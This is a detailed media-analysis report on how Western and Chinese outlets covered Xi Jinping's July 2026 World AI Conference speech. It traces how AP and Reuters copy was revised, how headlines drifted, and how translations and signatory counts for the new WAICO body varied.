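# How Western and Chinese Media Reported Xi Jinping's July 2026 Speech on AI Governance

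## The speech and the circumstances in which it was reported

On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping, China's president and Communist Party leader, opened the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai with a twenty-minute speech on how countries should govern artificial intelligence. WAIC is an annual event, partly a trade fair and partly a diplomatic meeting. The day before the speech, 29 countries had signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. The American business magazine Fortune called the speech an olive branch. Reuters and the US broadcaster NPR presented it as a bid for leadership. Chinese state media, which the state or the Party owns or runs, presented it as a proposal that the world had welcomed.

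### What Xi said

Two English versions of the speech are available. *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026) is the official one. The China newsletter Sinocism published the other, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Xi, 2026), alongside the Chinese original. The AI model Claude drafted that translation, and the newsletter edited it. The translators worded even the title differently, so a small difference in wording between two news reports is weak evidence of slant. The quotations here follow the official version.

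Xi began with the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where a group of young scholars first proposed the idea of artificial intelligence. He then asked how people should live with "thinking machines" and how AI could reach everyone while the gap between countries widens. His answer came as four "observations":

1. Countries should be open. They should encourage open source and sharing, and use AI to upgrade old industries as well as to build new ones.
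2. Countries should take risk seriously. They need laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI stays under human control. In the same paragraph Xi called on them to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" and to oppose placing one country's security above that of others.
3. AI should not wear away the world's cultural diversity, and humanity's common values should shape the values of AI.
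4. Countries should govern AI together. Xi gave the United Nations an important role, asked for closer alignment of rules and technical standards, and wanted a global framework based on consensus "at an early date". Help for the Global South, the loose name for developing countries, would prevent "new historical injustice in AI".

The second observation is partly about the dangers of the technology and partly a complaint about how some governments respond to it. A reporter who quotes only one part gives readers a different impression of the speech.

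The best-known line comes later, outside the four observations. Xi said that no country should turn AI development into "a solo performance", and called instead for "a symphony of international cooperation". In his next sentence he announced that WAICO had come into being, so he was introducing the new organisation at least as much as he was criticising anyone. The German broadcaster DW quoted the line, as did *Chinese President Xi Jinping urges equitable development at Shanghai AI forum* (Lim and Lim, 2026) in Singapore's Straits Times. The summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), leaves it out. The summary went online at 16:09, about an hour and a half before the state news agency Xinhua posted the full English text of the speech.

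Xi made three concrete pledges, all for the next five years:

- China will give developing countries 5,000 places in "AI training and seminar programs", or about 1,000 a year.
- It will set up centres for cooperation on AI applications with six groupings: BRICS, the African Union, the Arab League, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, and the regional blocs of Southeast Asia (ASEAN) and of Latin America and the Caribbean (CELAC).
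- It will let 30 countries use MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system that runs on AI.

Xi did not give a budget for any of this, name the 30 countries, or say how long the training would last.

Near the end he also asked governments to "forestall loss of control" (in Chinese, 失控).

### What is missing from the text

Xi mentioned the United States once in the speech, as the location of Dartmouth. He named no rival and did not mention export controls, chips, American AI companies or the AI talks that Beijing and Washington had agreed to hold. He made no offer addressed to Washington.

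Reporters therefore had to supply the American side of the story themselves. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune, called the remark about national security "a longstanding Chinese complaint" and explained it by pointing to American-led restrictions on technology. That reading is almost certainly right, but it is the reporters' inference. Their paraphrase that AI "should not be dominated by any single nation" is looser, because the official English text never uses the verb "dominate" and its image of a soloist is milder than that of a hegemon.

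### Why it was news

Xi had never appeared at WAIC before. Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranking leader, gave the keynote in 2024 and 2025, as Lim and Lim noted. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies pointed out that the full text of the speech was public, which was rarer still. Xi's most substantial earlier remarks on AI came from study sessions of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, and outsiders saw only summaries of those.

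The presidents or prime ministers of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand spoke after Xi, as did UN Secretary-General António Guterres. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) gives official attendance as 102 "countries and international organizations", so fewer than 102 countries were represented.

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, launched its Kimi K3 model on 16 July, the day of the WAICO signing. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company promised to release all of them by 27 July, which would make K3 an open-weight model that anyone may download and run. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that developers in blind tests preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding, which creates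 the part of a website that users see. In a broader ranking of text answers, K3 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios cautioned that the model had been out for only hours.

The Nasdaq Composite fell 1.4 per cent on the Friday Xi spoke, and MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* described K3 as adding to a sell-off in technology shares. DigiChina's editors called the release "seemingly coordinated" with the conference but offered no evidence beyond the timing, which is suggestive. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. Nobody outside the company could therefore download K3 when Xi praised open source, although journalists were citing it as the example.

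Export controls were also part of the background. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Ng and Chan wrote that such restrictions had spurred China to develop its own technology and intensified the rivalry. By July the dispute had spread from chips to models. Lim and Lim mentioned recent American export restrictions on Claude, the model family of the US company Anthropic. Anthropic and others accused Chinese developers of illicit "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model. Beijing called the accusation groundless.

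Yet the two governments were also talking, or preparing to. President Donald Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, and the following week a Chinese spokesman confirmed that Trump and Xi had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence", according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. After the conference, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group wrote in the DigiChina forum that the dialogue was "still taking shape". Journalists therefore had facts to support presenting the speech as part of either a rivalry or a thaw.

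*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026), the Chinese Foreign Ministry's transcript of that day's briefing in Beijing, gives some idea of what other news was competing for attention. Two Chinese outlets, the broadcaster CCTV and The Paper, asked about the speech and WAICO. Reuters asked about Trump's claim, made the day before, that declassified intelligence showed Chinese interference in US elections. The Associated Press asked whether this would affect a possible visit by Xi to the United States in September, and Bloomberg asked about shorter American visas for foreign journalists. No foreign reporter in the transcript asked about AI.

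### WAICO, and whether China is one of the 29

Li Qiang had proposed WAICO at WAIC a year earlier, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Its founding agreement lets any state join and sets up a Council to take decisions and a Secretariat to carry them out. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, lists three priorities: training and other "capacity building", matching countries that need AI technology with suppliers, and support for the UN's work. Lim and Lim mistakenly called WAICO, whose members are states, non-governmental.

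China is one of the 29 founding signatories, though reports disagree on this. The confusion began with the first official accounts. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports in one paragraph that Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and in the next that representatives of "the 29 countries, including Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia" signed, which leaves it unclear whether the 29 include China. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has the same ambiguity. Ng and Chan wrote that 29 countries signed "with China", which would make 30 signatories in total.

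Other reports counted China among the 29 signatories. The headline of Paulinus's (2026) report in the Nigerian newspaper The Sun, *China, Russia, Brazil, 26 other countries to establish World AI Cooperation Organization*, adds up to 29 with China included. A day after the signing, Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) clarified the agency's own wording by describing Wang Yi's signature and then those of "the other countries". SESEC's list confirms this count, since it names 29 original signatories including China. The regional figures in AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), 10 African and 12 Asian countries with Russia listed separately, are consistent with that list.

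| Region, as SESEC groups them | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30–31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Laos, Cambodia, Myanmar, Indonesia, Pakistan, Malaysia, Oman | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | South Africa, Lesotho, Mozambique, Zambia, Kenya, Ethiopia, Congo (Brazzaville), Cameroon, Senegal, Algeria | Tanzania, Sudan, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
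| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

The dates in the last column come from Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Those eight brought the total to 37. *我国正推动世界人工智能合作组织实体化运行进程，已有 38 国作为创始成员国加入* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports an official of China's state planning commission as saying that the total was 38 by 3 November and that work to turn WAICO into a functioning body was still in progress. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement only on 6 November. When Xi said in July that WAICO had "come into being", it had signatories and a host city, but its leadership was not settled and China, its main sponsor, had not ratified the agreement.

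Many reports contrasted WAICO with Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from critical minerals and energy to semiconductors. The Hudson Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, dates Pax Silica's founding declaration to 12 December 2025. The first signatories were the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom. The EU joined in June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). ITIF (2026), another Washington think tank, counted 25 signatories by August. It treats the AI Opportunity Statement, a US-backed declaration with 35 signatories, as a separate document, and news reports that conflate the two get the numbers wrong.

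George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy in Washington, told the Associated Press that WAICO can be viewed as China's answer to Pax Silica. Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025, more than four months before Pax Silica existed, so it cannot have started as an answer to Pax Silica, though it may have become one.

### Four questions to put to a news report

News researchers call this kind of difference a difference of frame. *Framing* (1993), by the American political communication scholar Robert Entman, contains the most widely used definition. To frame, he wrote, is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, explanation of its cause, moral judgement and remedy. His example was American foreign news during the Cold War, in which journalists presented civil wars as the problem, communist rebels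 as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral judgement and US support for the other side as the remedy. Every fact in such a report could be true, because the frame lay in which facts journalists put first and which they left out.

Entman's four elements turn easily into questions for any article about the speech. Xi's own text answers them like this:

1. *What is the problem?* AI carries risks, and its benefits are spreading unequally. Some countries also use security as a pretext.
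2. *Who or what caused it?* Xi blamed nobody by name.
3. *How does the writer judge Xi's proposal?* Xi himself presented it as the work of "a responsible major country" that supplies public goods.
4. *What should follow?* Countries should work through WAICO and the UN, agree on common rules, and train people in the Global South.

Entman did not expect every text to contain all four elements, and a short agency report may omit the third or fourth. The second question, about the cause, is probably the most revealing for this speech. Xi did not name a cause, so each newsroom had to decide whether to identify it as the United States and, if so, whom to cite.

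The comparison below uses named articles rather than a statistical sample. It can show how a particular reporter or editor handled the speech, but not how common any frame was in Western or Chinese media as a whole. Counting headlines would not show this either, because many outlets publish the same agency report under their own headlines.

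## One Associated Press report under several headlines

Fortune's "olive branch" article came from the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency. On 19 July, New Zealand's TVNZ ran almost the same text, word for word, as the Associated Press' *China's Xi chides US for its curbs on tech and AI sharing* (2026). Fortune's headline presented Xi as offering peace, while TVNZ's presented him as scolding the United States.

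### How agency copy reaches readers

AP supplies text and pictures to newspapers, broadcasters and websites that pay for the service, so a newspaper in Winnipeg can cover a conference in Shanghai without sending anyone. Three AP journalists worked on this report. Han Guan Ng was in Shanghai, where he also took the photograph of Xi waving that ran with many versions of the report. Chan Ho-him wrote from Hong Kong, and Ken Moritsugu contributed from Beijing.

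News agencies publish a short version of a report soon after an event, then replace it with a longer one that adds background and comment. ABC News' *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) is the early version, about 400 words long. ABC posted it at 1:38 am in New York (1:38 pm in Shanghai). The later version, which PBS published as Ng and Chan's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (2026), has nearly 700 words. Netscape's copy of the later version has the same 32-character AP story number as ABC's early one, so AP was revising a single report.

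AP also writes a headline and sends it with the text. The Winnipeg Free Press posted the early version, Chan and Ng's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026), at 1:42 am New York time. Newsday (2026), a Long Island newspaper, posted it in the same minute under the same eighteen-word headline, tagged "Wires bot". Software at both papers probably posted whatever AP sent, since two editors could hardly have matched the headline and the minute independently.

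A news outlet that subscribes to AP can keep its headline, trim it or write a new one. ABC cut the second half of AP's early headline, "as US curbs squeeze China's tech access", but the web address of ABC's page still includes "us" from the missing words. The Irish Examiner also left the United States out of its headline for the Associated Press' *Chinese president calls for global governance effort over AI* (2026). The trade site Broadband Breakfast kept AP's later headline for the Associated Press' *China's Xi Calls for More Global Efforts to Guide AI* (2026) and added its own line about AI cooperation centres.

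Editors changed the text itself much less. Fortune, PBS, Newsday and TVNZ all printed a slip from AP's later version, "a visit by U.S. President Donald Trump's to Beijing". When TVNZ changed AP's "U.S." to its own style, "US", it also removed the full stop that ended a sentence, leaving "catching up with the US China's five-year plan". The Australian site Michael West Media has the same error.

AP's count of 29 WAICO signatories besides China was a more serious mistake, and it spread the same way. Fortune, NPR, PBS, TVNZ, Newsday and Michael West Media all repeated it. A reader who compared two of these outlets would have thought the number was confirmed.

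### Copies that hide where they came from

Some outlets got the AP report through a second news agency. Michael West Media took its text from the Australian Associated Press (AAP) and ran it under the same short headline as ABC's. AAP's editors had changed the spelling, put Xi's promises into reported speech ("would provide" for "will provide") and simplified the description of the weather-warning system. The article ends with a credit to AAP and a paragraph praising it, while AP's name appears only beside a photograph.

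NPR posted the Associated Press story on its website at 3:17 am New York time, using AP's early headline and clearly crediting the agency. It also passed the story to local member stations, including WYSU in Ohio, Michigan Public, and KCLU in California. The WYSU and Michigan Public pages end the story with "Copyright 2026 NPR", so a reader could easily mistake it for NPR's own reporting. NPR's journalists covered the speech in a separate radio report on 20 July.

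NPR itself changed how it categorized the web story. Stealth Edit Watch, a site that logs changes to news pages, compared two captures of the page and found that the article was the same in both, but NPR had moved it from "Asia" to a special series, "U.S. vs. China: Inside a great power rivalry". Readers who came to the page after the change saw the series title before the headline.

NPR and ABC also chose different summary lines for the same early AP text. ABC used a line about Xi promising "more support to other countries", and NPR used AP's sentence about American-led restrictions blocking China from advanced technology. Both are accurate, but a reader who sees only the headline and summary in a search result would think the speech was about aid if the result came from ABC, and about US policy if it came from NPR.

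The table lists six outlets in order of publication. Times are for New York, and Shanghai is twelve hours ahead.

| Outlet | Posted | Headline | AP text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsday | 17 July, 1:42 am | "China's Xi calls for … global effort in AI, as US curbs squeeze China's tech access" | Later version, after an update |
| Michael West Media | 17 July, 2:04 am | "China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI" | Early version, edited by AAP |
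| NPR's website | 17 July, 3:17 am | Same as Newsday's | Early version |
| Fortune | 17 July, 11:37 am | "Xi offers AI olive branch to the world, calling for 'symphony of global cooperation'" | Later version |
| PBS | 17 July, 1:07 pm | "China's Xi calls for more global efforts …, chides U.S. for its curbs on tech sharing" | Later version |
| TVNZ | 19 July (New Zealand date) | "China's Xi chides US for its curbs on tech and AI sharing" | Later version, New Zealand spelling |

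Only Fortune's headline mentioned an olive branch. Neither of the two headlines AP sent out that day contains the phrase, so an editor at Fortune almost certainly added it.

### What AP changed during the day

| | Early version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of the headline | "as US curbs squeeze China's tech access" | "chides US for its curbs on tech sharing" |
| Effect of American restrictions | "intensifying the tech race" | "intensifying the rivalry" |
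| Order of Xi's pledges | Training, regional cooperation, weather tool | Regional cooperation, weather tool, training |
| "Historical injustice in AI" | Absent | One sentence |
| WAICO | State media's description only | The same description, under a subheading that calls WAICO a "response to the U.S." |
| Analyst | None | George Chen of The Asia Group |
| Pax Silica and the US–China dialogue on AI | Absent | Both included |
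| Chinese models named | DeepSeek | DeepSeek, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 |
| American accusations of "distillation" | Absent | Included, with Beijing's denial |

The headline changed from describing a US action that affected China to describing Xi as targeting the United States, although AP had no new remark by Xi about Washington. Both versions carry the same two long quotations from him, and the later one adds only the fragment "historical injustice in AI". This leaves out a word from the official English, "new historical injustice", which implies that AI could repeat older wrongs.

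The other additions are background and comment. The words "U.S.", "United States", "America" and "American" appear three times in total in the early text and fourteen times in the later one. Some of the new material suggests conflict, such as the accusations of distillation, and some suggests improving relations, such as the planned dialogue. Chen, an analyst who sees WAICO as an answer to Pax Silica, is the only person AP cited for the subheading about a "response to the U.S.".

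The small change from "tech race" to "rivalry" widens the subject, since a rivalry between two economies may be about anything, not just technology.

The headline phrase "Chides US for its curbs on tech sharing" also goes further than the speech, in which Xi criticised no country by name. AP's reporters kept Xi's words separate from their own explanation in the article, but the headline combines them, so an inference reads like something Xi said. TVNZ then cut the first half of AP's headline, which described Xi's proposal on global efforts to guide AI.

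It is hard to determine exactly when AP switched to the later text. ABC last refreshed its page at 3:26 am New York time and still had the early text. Netscape's copy of the later text is stamped 3:45 am, but that may be the time of an earlier version. AP had certainly finished the switch by 11:37 am, when Fortune published the report. NPR's page still had the early text in both captures that Stealth Edit Watch compared, so NPR's readers did not learn from this article about the US–China dialogue, Pax Silica or the dispute over distillation.

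AP's early headline probably influenced coverage beyond AP's own subscribers. At 6:03 am New York time, Euronews published *Xi urges united global AI push* (2026) by its reporter Una Hajdari. The headline continues "as US bans squeeze China's tech access", which is AP's clause with "curbs" changed to the stronger "bans". Euronews also published the story in twelve other languages, and all twelve web addresses mention American restrictions. A count of headlines would therefore include thirteen that link the speech to US policy, all from one newsroom and very likely all based on one AP headline.

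### Does "olive branch" fit the article?

An olive branch is an offer of peace to an opponent, so for Fortune's headline to fit, the article should describe a quarrel and something Xi offered to end it.

Ng and Chan did cover the quarrel between China and the United States. They reported in their first sentence that Xi had repeated China's objections to "overstretching" national security, and in their second paragraph they described American-led restrictions on technology. Further down, they quoted Chen as saying that China would not let America have a monopoly on AI technology, and reported that American politicians and companies accuse Chinese developers of illicit copying, which Beijing denies.

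The article also reports Xi's pledges, which went to developing countries and to six groupings, none of which includes the United States. He did not propose to relax any Chinese restriction, discuss distillation or give up anything that Washington objects to. The most conciliatory fact in the article is the agreement to hold a US–China dialogue on AI, but it dated from May, and AP did not present it as part of the speech.

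In the middle of the same AP text, PBS inserted a link to another PBS story, about China restricting exports to American defence firms in response to US sanctions.

Fortune's headline can reasonably be defended. In it, Xi offers the olive branch "to the world", not to Washington, and he did make offers to much of the world. The headline also quotes the symphony line, the friendliest sentence in the article. An editor might add that Xi chose not to attack the United States by name, and that "olive branch" is often used loosely to mean "friendly gesture".

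This defence identifies the recipients correctly but doesn't justify the metaphor. The African Union and the Arab League had no dispute with China over AI that called for a peace offering, and what Xi offered them was closer to aid. The United States is the only opponent in the article, so many readers will assume that "the world" includes it and that Xi was trying to mend relations with it. Xi did not mention the United States, but this is weak evidence that he was being conciliatory, since Chinese leaders often criticise Washington without naming it. AP itself described the complaint as longstanding.

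The headline is therefore misleading, though Fortune invented nothing. It summarised the pledges and the call for cooperation in AP's article as an olive branch, a metaphor AP's reporters had not used, and left out the complaint. "Xi offers AI training to developing countries and criticises security curbs" would have been less vivid but more accurate. In Entman's terms, the olive branch adds a moral judgement by presenting Xi as the peacemaker, while "chides US" adds a cause. Fortune is an American magazine, yet its headline was kinder to Xi than AP's, so an outlet's nationality is not a reliable guide to its frame.

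### Two translations of the symphony line

AP quoted Xi as calling for "a symphony of global cooperation". The phrase in the official English text is "a symphony of international cooperation". The meaning is practically the same, but the difference helps show where an outlet got its quotation.

AP's version was online by 1:38 pm in Shanghai. Xinhua posted the full English text about four hours later, so AP's reporters must have translated the line themselves or relied on an interpreter. They kept their wording when they revised the report.

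The French agency AFP used the official wording, "international cooperation". The phrase appears in *China's Xi says AI should not be dominated by one country* (2026), an AFP report published by The Jakarta Post, and in Vaid's *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (2026), written for DW with material from Reuters and AFP. AFP may have waited for the official translation or received a copy early.

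One word is thin evidence, because two translators could easily choose "global" independently. The remark about security is a better test:

- AP has Xi opposing "the practice of overstretching the concept of national security".
- AFP and the official text have "overstretching the national security concept".

An article that agrees with AP on both lines almost certainly took them from AP.

A matching paraphrase is less useful for identifying which agency an outlet used. AP and AFP translated Xi's line differently, but both paraphrased it as saying that AI should not be "dominated" by a single country, a word that is not in the official English. The Jakarta Post used this paraphrase in its headline, but the word "dominated" alone does not indicate which agency it came from.

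ChinaTechNews ran a third headline, *AI should not be a 'solo performance' but 'symphony of global collaboration'* (2026). The report has a staff byline, but it cites the South China Morning Post and uses a picture from the server of the Daily Excelsior, an Indian newspaper. It misreports Xi's 5,000 training places as "5,000 research projects in AI", though it is unclear where the error began.

Fortune's headline quotes AP's translation, "symphony of global cooperation", although the official text had been online for about six hours when Fortune published. The headline writer evidently worked from AP's article, which has the complaint about "overstretching" in its first sentence.

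## Reports that presented the speech as a bid for leadership

AP's subscribers ran headlines about a call for more global effort, but Reuters, AP's main competitor, headlined its report "Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order, challenging US dominance". Chen, Hall and Baptista (2026) wrote in the report's first sentence that Xi "cast Beijing as the champion of a new global AI order" and used the conference to challenge American influence over the rules for AI.

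Xi neither said that China should lead nor spoke of a new AI order. Both descriptions came from reporters, who may still have been right, depending on what evidence they had. Other outlets soon repeated these descriptions with fewer caveats.

### The evidence in the Reuters report

Like AP, Reuters published more than one version of its report. The Pakistani broadcaster Aaj TV posted an early one, *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* (2026), at 3:23 pm Shanghai time. The only analyst in it is George Chen of The Asia Group, who said that China was "going to lead the world" in both AI technology and standards. Reuters put "lead the world" in a subheading. AP also relied on Chen for its subheading about WAICO as a "response to the U.S.". An editor who compared the two agencies' reports could have mistaken one consultant's views for agreement among experts.

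Aaj TV's copy also quotes George Chen as saying that Xi's message could be "viewed as a warning". The later version omits that remark but includes better evidence, a commentary published the day before the speech by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Yuyuan Tantian said China wanted to build "another order" around an open-source AI ecosystem. Of all the Chinese statements in the Reuters report, this is the closest to the headline. But it did not come from Xi, and Reuters was already using the headline in the earlier version, which did not include the commentary.

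The later version also quotes Alfredo Montufar-Helu of Ankura China Advisors, who described Xi as "laying out China's view on AI", a much milder reading than George Chen's. The reporters also noted that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's leading models, which conflicts with the image of a champion of open technology.

Both versions include the unsourced claim that the speech "pitched China's AI coalition as a rival" to Pax Silica, which Xi did not mention.

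### "Historic opportunity" and "public good"

Two of Reuters' paraphrases attach Xi's words to things he had not attached them to.

Chen and colleagues wrote that Xi urged countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI. In the official English version, *Full text*, Xi (2026) asked countries to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". His previous sentence describes AI as a new engine of growth that is moving "from the digital world into the physical world". The opportunity is therefore the stage AI has reached, and open source is one of the things countries should encourage while it lasts. The Chinese text, as printed in People's Daily (2026), separates the two further by putting them in parallel instructions, 要抓住难得的历史性机遇 ("seize the rare historic opportunity") and 鼓励开源开放 ("encourage open source and openness").

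The reporters probably had no official English version of this passage when they first wrote. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), online by 11:47 am, omits the "historic opportunity". A longer summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs includes it, but the ministry posted the summary 46 minutes after Aaj TV published the Reuters text. Aaj TV's copy has "the rare and historic opportunity", with an extra "and", so Reuters must have translated the phrase or taken it from an interpreter.

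The slip is small, but it changes how the speech comes across. Chinese companies publish many of the best open models, so an appeal to seize the opportunity of open-source AI sounds like an appeal to use Chinese products. Xi used the words "open source" only once in the speech, but Reuters was still right to pick out the subject. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China called his renewed support for open source notable, because observers had begun to doubt that Chinese companies could keep giving away models that cost so much to train and carry growing risks.

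The second paraphrase is further from the text. According to Chen and colleagues, the speech amounted to "framing its open-source models as a global public good". Xi did say that China was committed to "providing international public goods relating to AI", and he went on to list what he had in mind:

- a UN General Assembly resolution on building AI capacity, which China had promoted
- an action plan on the same subject
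- an initiative for international cooperation on applying AI
- WAICO

These are all diplomatic documents or institutions. Xi did not mention any Chinese AI company or its models anywhere in the speech.

However, Chinese officials have made the argument that Reuters attributed to Xi. Chen and colleagues reported that at a UN meeting a week earlier, China had promoted its cheap open-source models as a way to narrow the gap in access. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, quoted a line about "contributing global public scientific goods to the Global South" from the Chinese planning agency's new action plan. Reuters' phrase reasonably summarizes what China had been telling other governments that month, but it doesn't accurately describe this speech.

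Reuters' readers could at least tell from the word "framing" that this was an interpretation. That was less clear to viewers of the Taiwanese broadcaster TaiwanPlus. *China Challenges US Dominance at Global AI Conference* (Chen and LaMattina, 2026) played a clip of Xi talking about training for the Global South. The narration then continued, "He framed China's open-source models as a public good", so anyone watching would assume that Xi had called them that.

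### How a challenge became a vow

The American news site Semafor published a short newsletter item, *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026), at 8:38 pm Shanghai time (8:38 am in New York). Aaj TV had posted Reuters' text more than five hours earlier, and AsiaOne's *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* (2026), another copy with the same headline, had been up for nearly three hours. Semafor's item follows Reuters' opening closely but makes a stronger claim.

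| Source | What Xi did, in the source's words |
|---|---|
| Xi, official English | AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country" |
| Chen and colleagues, first sentence | Used the conference to "challenge U.S. influence over the rules" |
| Chen and colleagues, headline | "challenging US dominance" |
| Semafor | "vowing to challenge US dominance of the sector" |

Reuters' first sentence described a contest for "influence over the rules", which is a matter for diplomats. The headline used "dominance" instead, which could also cover technology and markets. Semafor then wrote of dominance "of the sector" and named the release of open-source models as the method, although Xi had announced no such release.

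The change of verb matters more. An observer can reasonably see a challenge in a speech even if the speaker would deny making one, but a vow has to be made by the speaker, and Xi made no such vow. Chen and colleagues had also written that Xi "avoided naming Washington". Semafor omitted this, the one detail that might have made a reader doubt that Xi had made the vow.

Some reports similarly changed Xi's remark about injustice. He asked countries to "prevent creating new historical injustice in AI". Reuters paraphrased him fairly closely, reporting that he warned against the emergence of "new historical injustices". Semafor reported him warning that they "were emerging", which turned a future danger into a present one. A photo caption in Vaid's DW report said Xi wanted to avoid "China suffering" such injustices, but he had been talking about the Global South.

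bne IntelliNews' *Xi positions China to challenge US grip on global AI rules* (2026), from a business news service that covers emerging markets, is a mixture of care and exaggeration. Its writers told readers that Xi "stopped short of naming Washington", and that it was other people who interpreted his remark on national security as criticism of export controls. But they also described the speech as "yet another direct blow" to American leadership of the sector. They cited the Chinese government's official summary for the "rare historic opportunity" presented by open-source AI. The summary has the quoted words, but it connects them to open source in the same way as the full speech. The rest of the sentence resembles Reuters', so a Reuters interpretation probably ended up with a Chinese government document cited as its source.

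Quartz (2026) wrote that Xi was "positioning Beijing as an alternative to Washington's approach", which is nearly Reuters' wording. The New York Sun's *China Bids for Global AI Leadership With Breakthrough Model, Third World Outreach* is more hostile in tone ("Communist China's president") but makes a narrower claim. It reports that Xi wanted China to champion developing countries that fear being left behind, which is quite close to what he said.

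*Xi tells World AI Conference no single country should monopolise AI*, published by the European technology site The Next Web, interpreted the speech without attributing the interpretation to Xi. It described the symphony line as aimed at developing countries "and, by implication, at Washington". It also commented that "a symphony, after all, still needs a conductor", which was clearly the writer's opinion and not a statement by Xi.

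### What other newsrooms used as evidence

Bloomberg's report has a friendly headline and a suspicious text. Anderson and Gan (2026), in *Xi promises AI for all in debut at China's top tech summit*, wrote that Xi wanted "collaboration without rivalries", and in the next paragraph that his presence was a signal of "China's ambitions to dominate" the technology. They offered several facts about China's position:

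- Chinese models' share of American companies' AI use on OpenRouter, an online marketplace for models, was close to 60 per cent, a record.
- Beijing had set aside two trillion yuan over five years for a network of data centres. That is about US$295 billion at the exchange rate AFP used the same day.
- Large American technology companies such as Meta and Microsoft planned to spend US$725 billion on AI in 2026 alone.

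The market share is evidence of success in one marketplace. The spending figures are evidence against future dominance, since a country outspent so heavily is not obviously on course for it. None of the three shows what Xi intended by the speech.

Anderson and Gan were more useful on what Xi left out, noting that he offered no concrete funding. They also reported that Shanghai's technology-heavy Star 50 share index fell 6 per cent once it was clear that he was offering no new investment or policies for the domestic industry, though they cited no trader or analyst for that explanation. Two of their details are wrong or doubtful. They wrote in their first sentence that Xi praised China's progress in "low-cost" AI, but the official text does not mention cost. They also turned 5,000 training places into "just 5,000 training courses", which would be a much larger offer.

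AFP was the most restrained of the agencies. In the AFP report that The Jakarta Post published, Ludovic Ehret led with Xi's call for cooperation and treated competition with the United States as background. He quoted Poe Zhao of the publication Hello China Tech, who said that the United States kept "a clear lead in advanced chips" while China was its closest competitor. This is hard to reconcile with Semafor, which listed "abundant access to chips" among China's advantages. AFP also cited figures from official bodies, including a value of 1.2 trillion yuan for China's AI market in 2025 and the World Intellectual Property Organization's count of more than 43,000 Chinese patent filings for generative AI in 2024–25. These figures help to explain the interest in Xi's views on AI, but they don't show whether he was bidding for leadership.

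The newsrooms did not agree on which restrictions Xi was complaining about. AP, bne IntelliNews and The Next Web connected his remark on national security with American limits on what China can buy. AFP, and Vaid after it, followed the same remark with American and European limits on technology imported from China. The remark fits both readings, so a newsroom that presented either as Xi's plain meaning would have been guessing.

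NPR correspondent John Ruwitch's radio report of 20 July, *Who should regulate global AI?* (Ruwitch, 2026), took the widest view. It began with the risks that governments want to control, from cyberattacks to biological weapons, and then presented China as stepping in where Washington had stepped back. Ruwitch correctly counted China among WAICO's 29 founding members, while NPR's website was still carrying AP's miscount. But he did not quote the speech, and he told listeners that Xi "wants to push Chinese AI models out into the world" without telling them that Xi had not mentioned those models in it.

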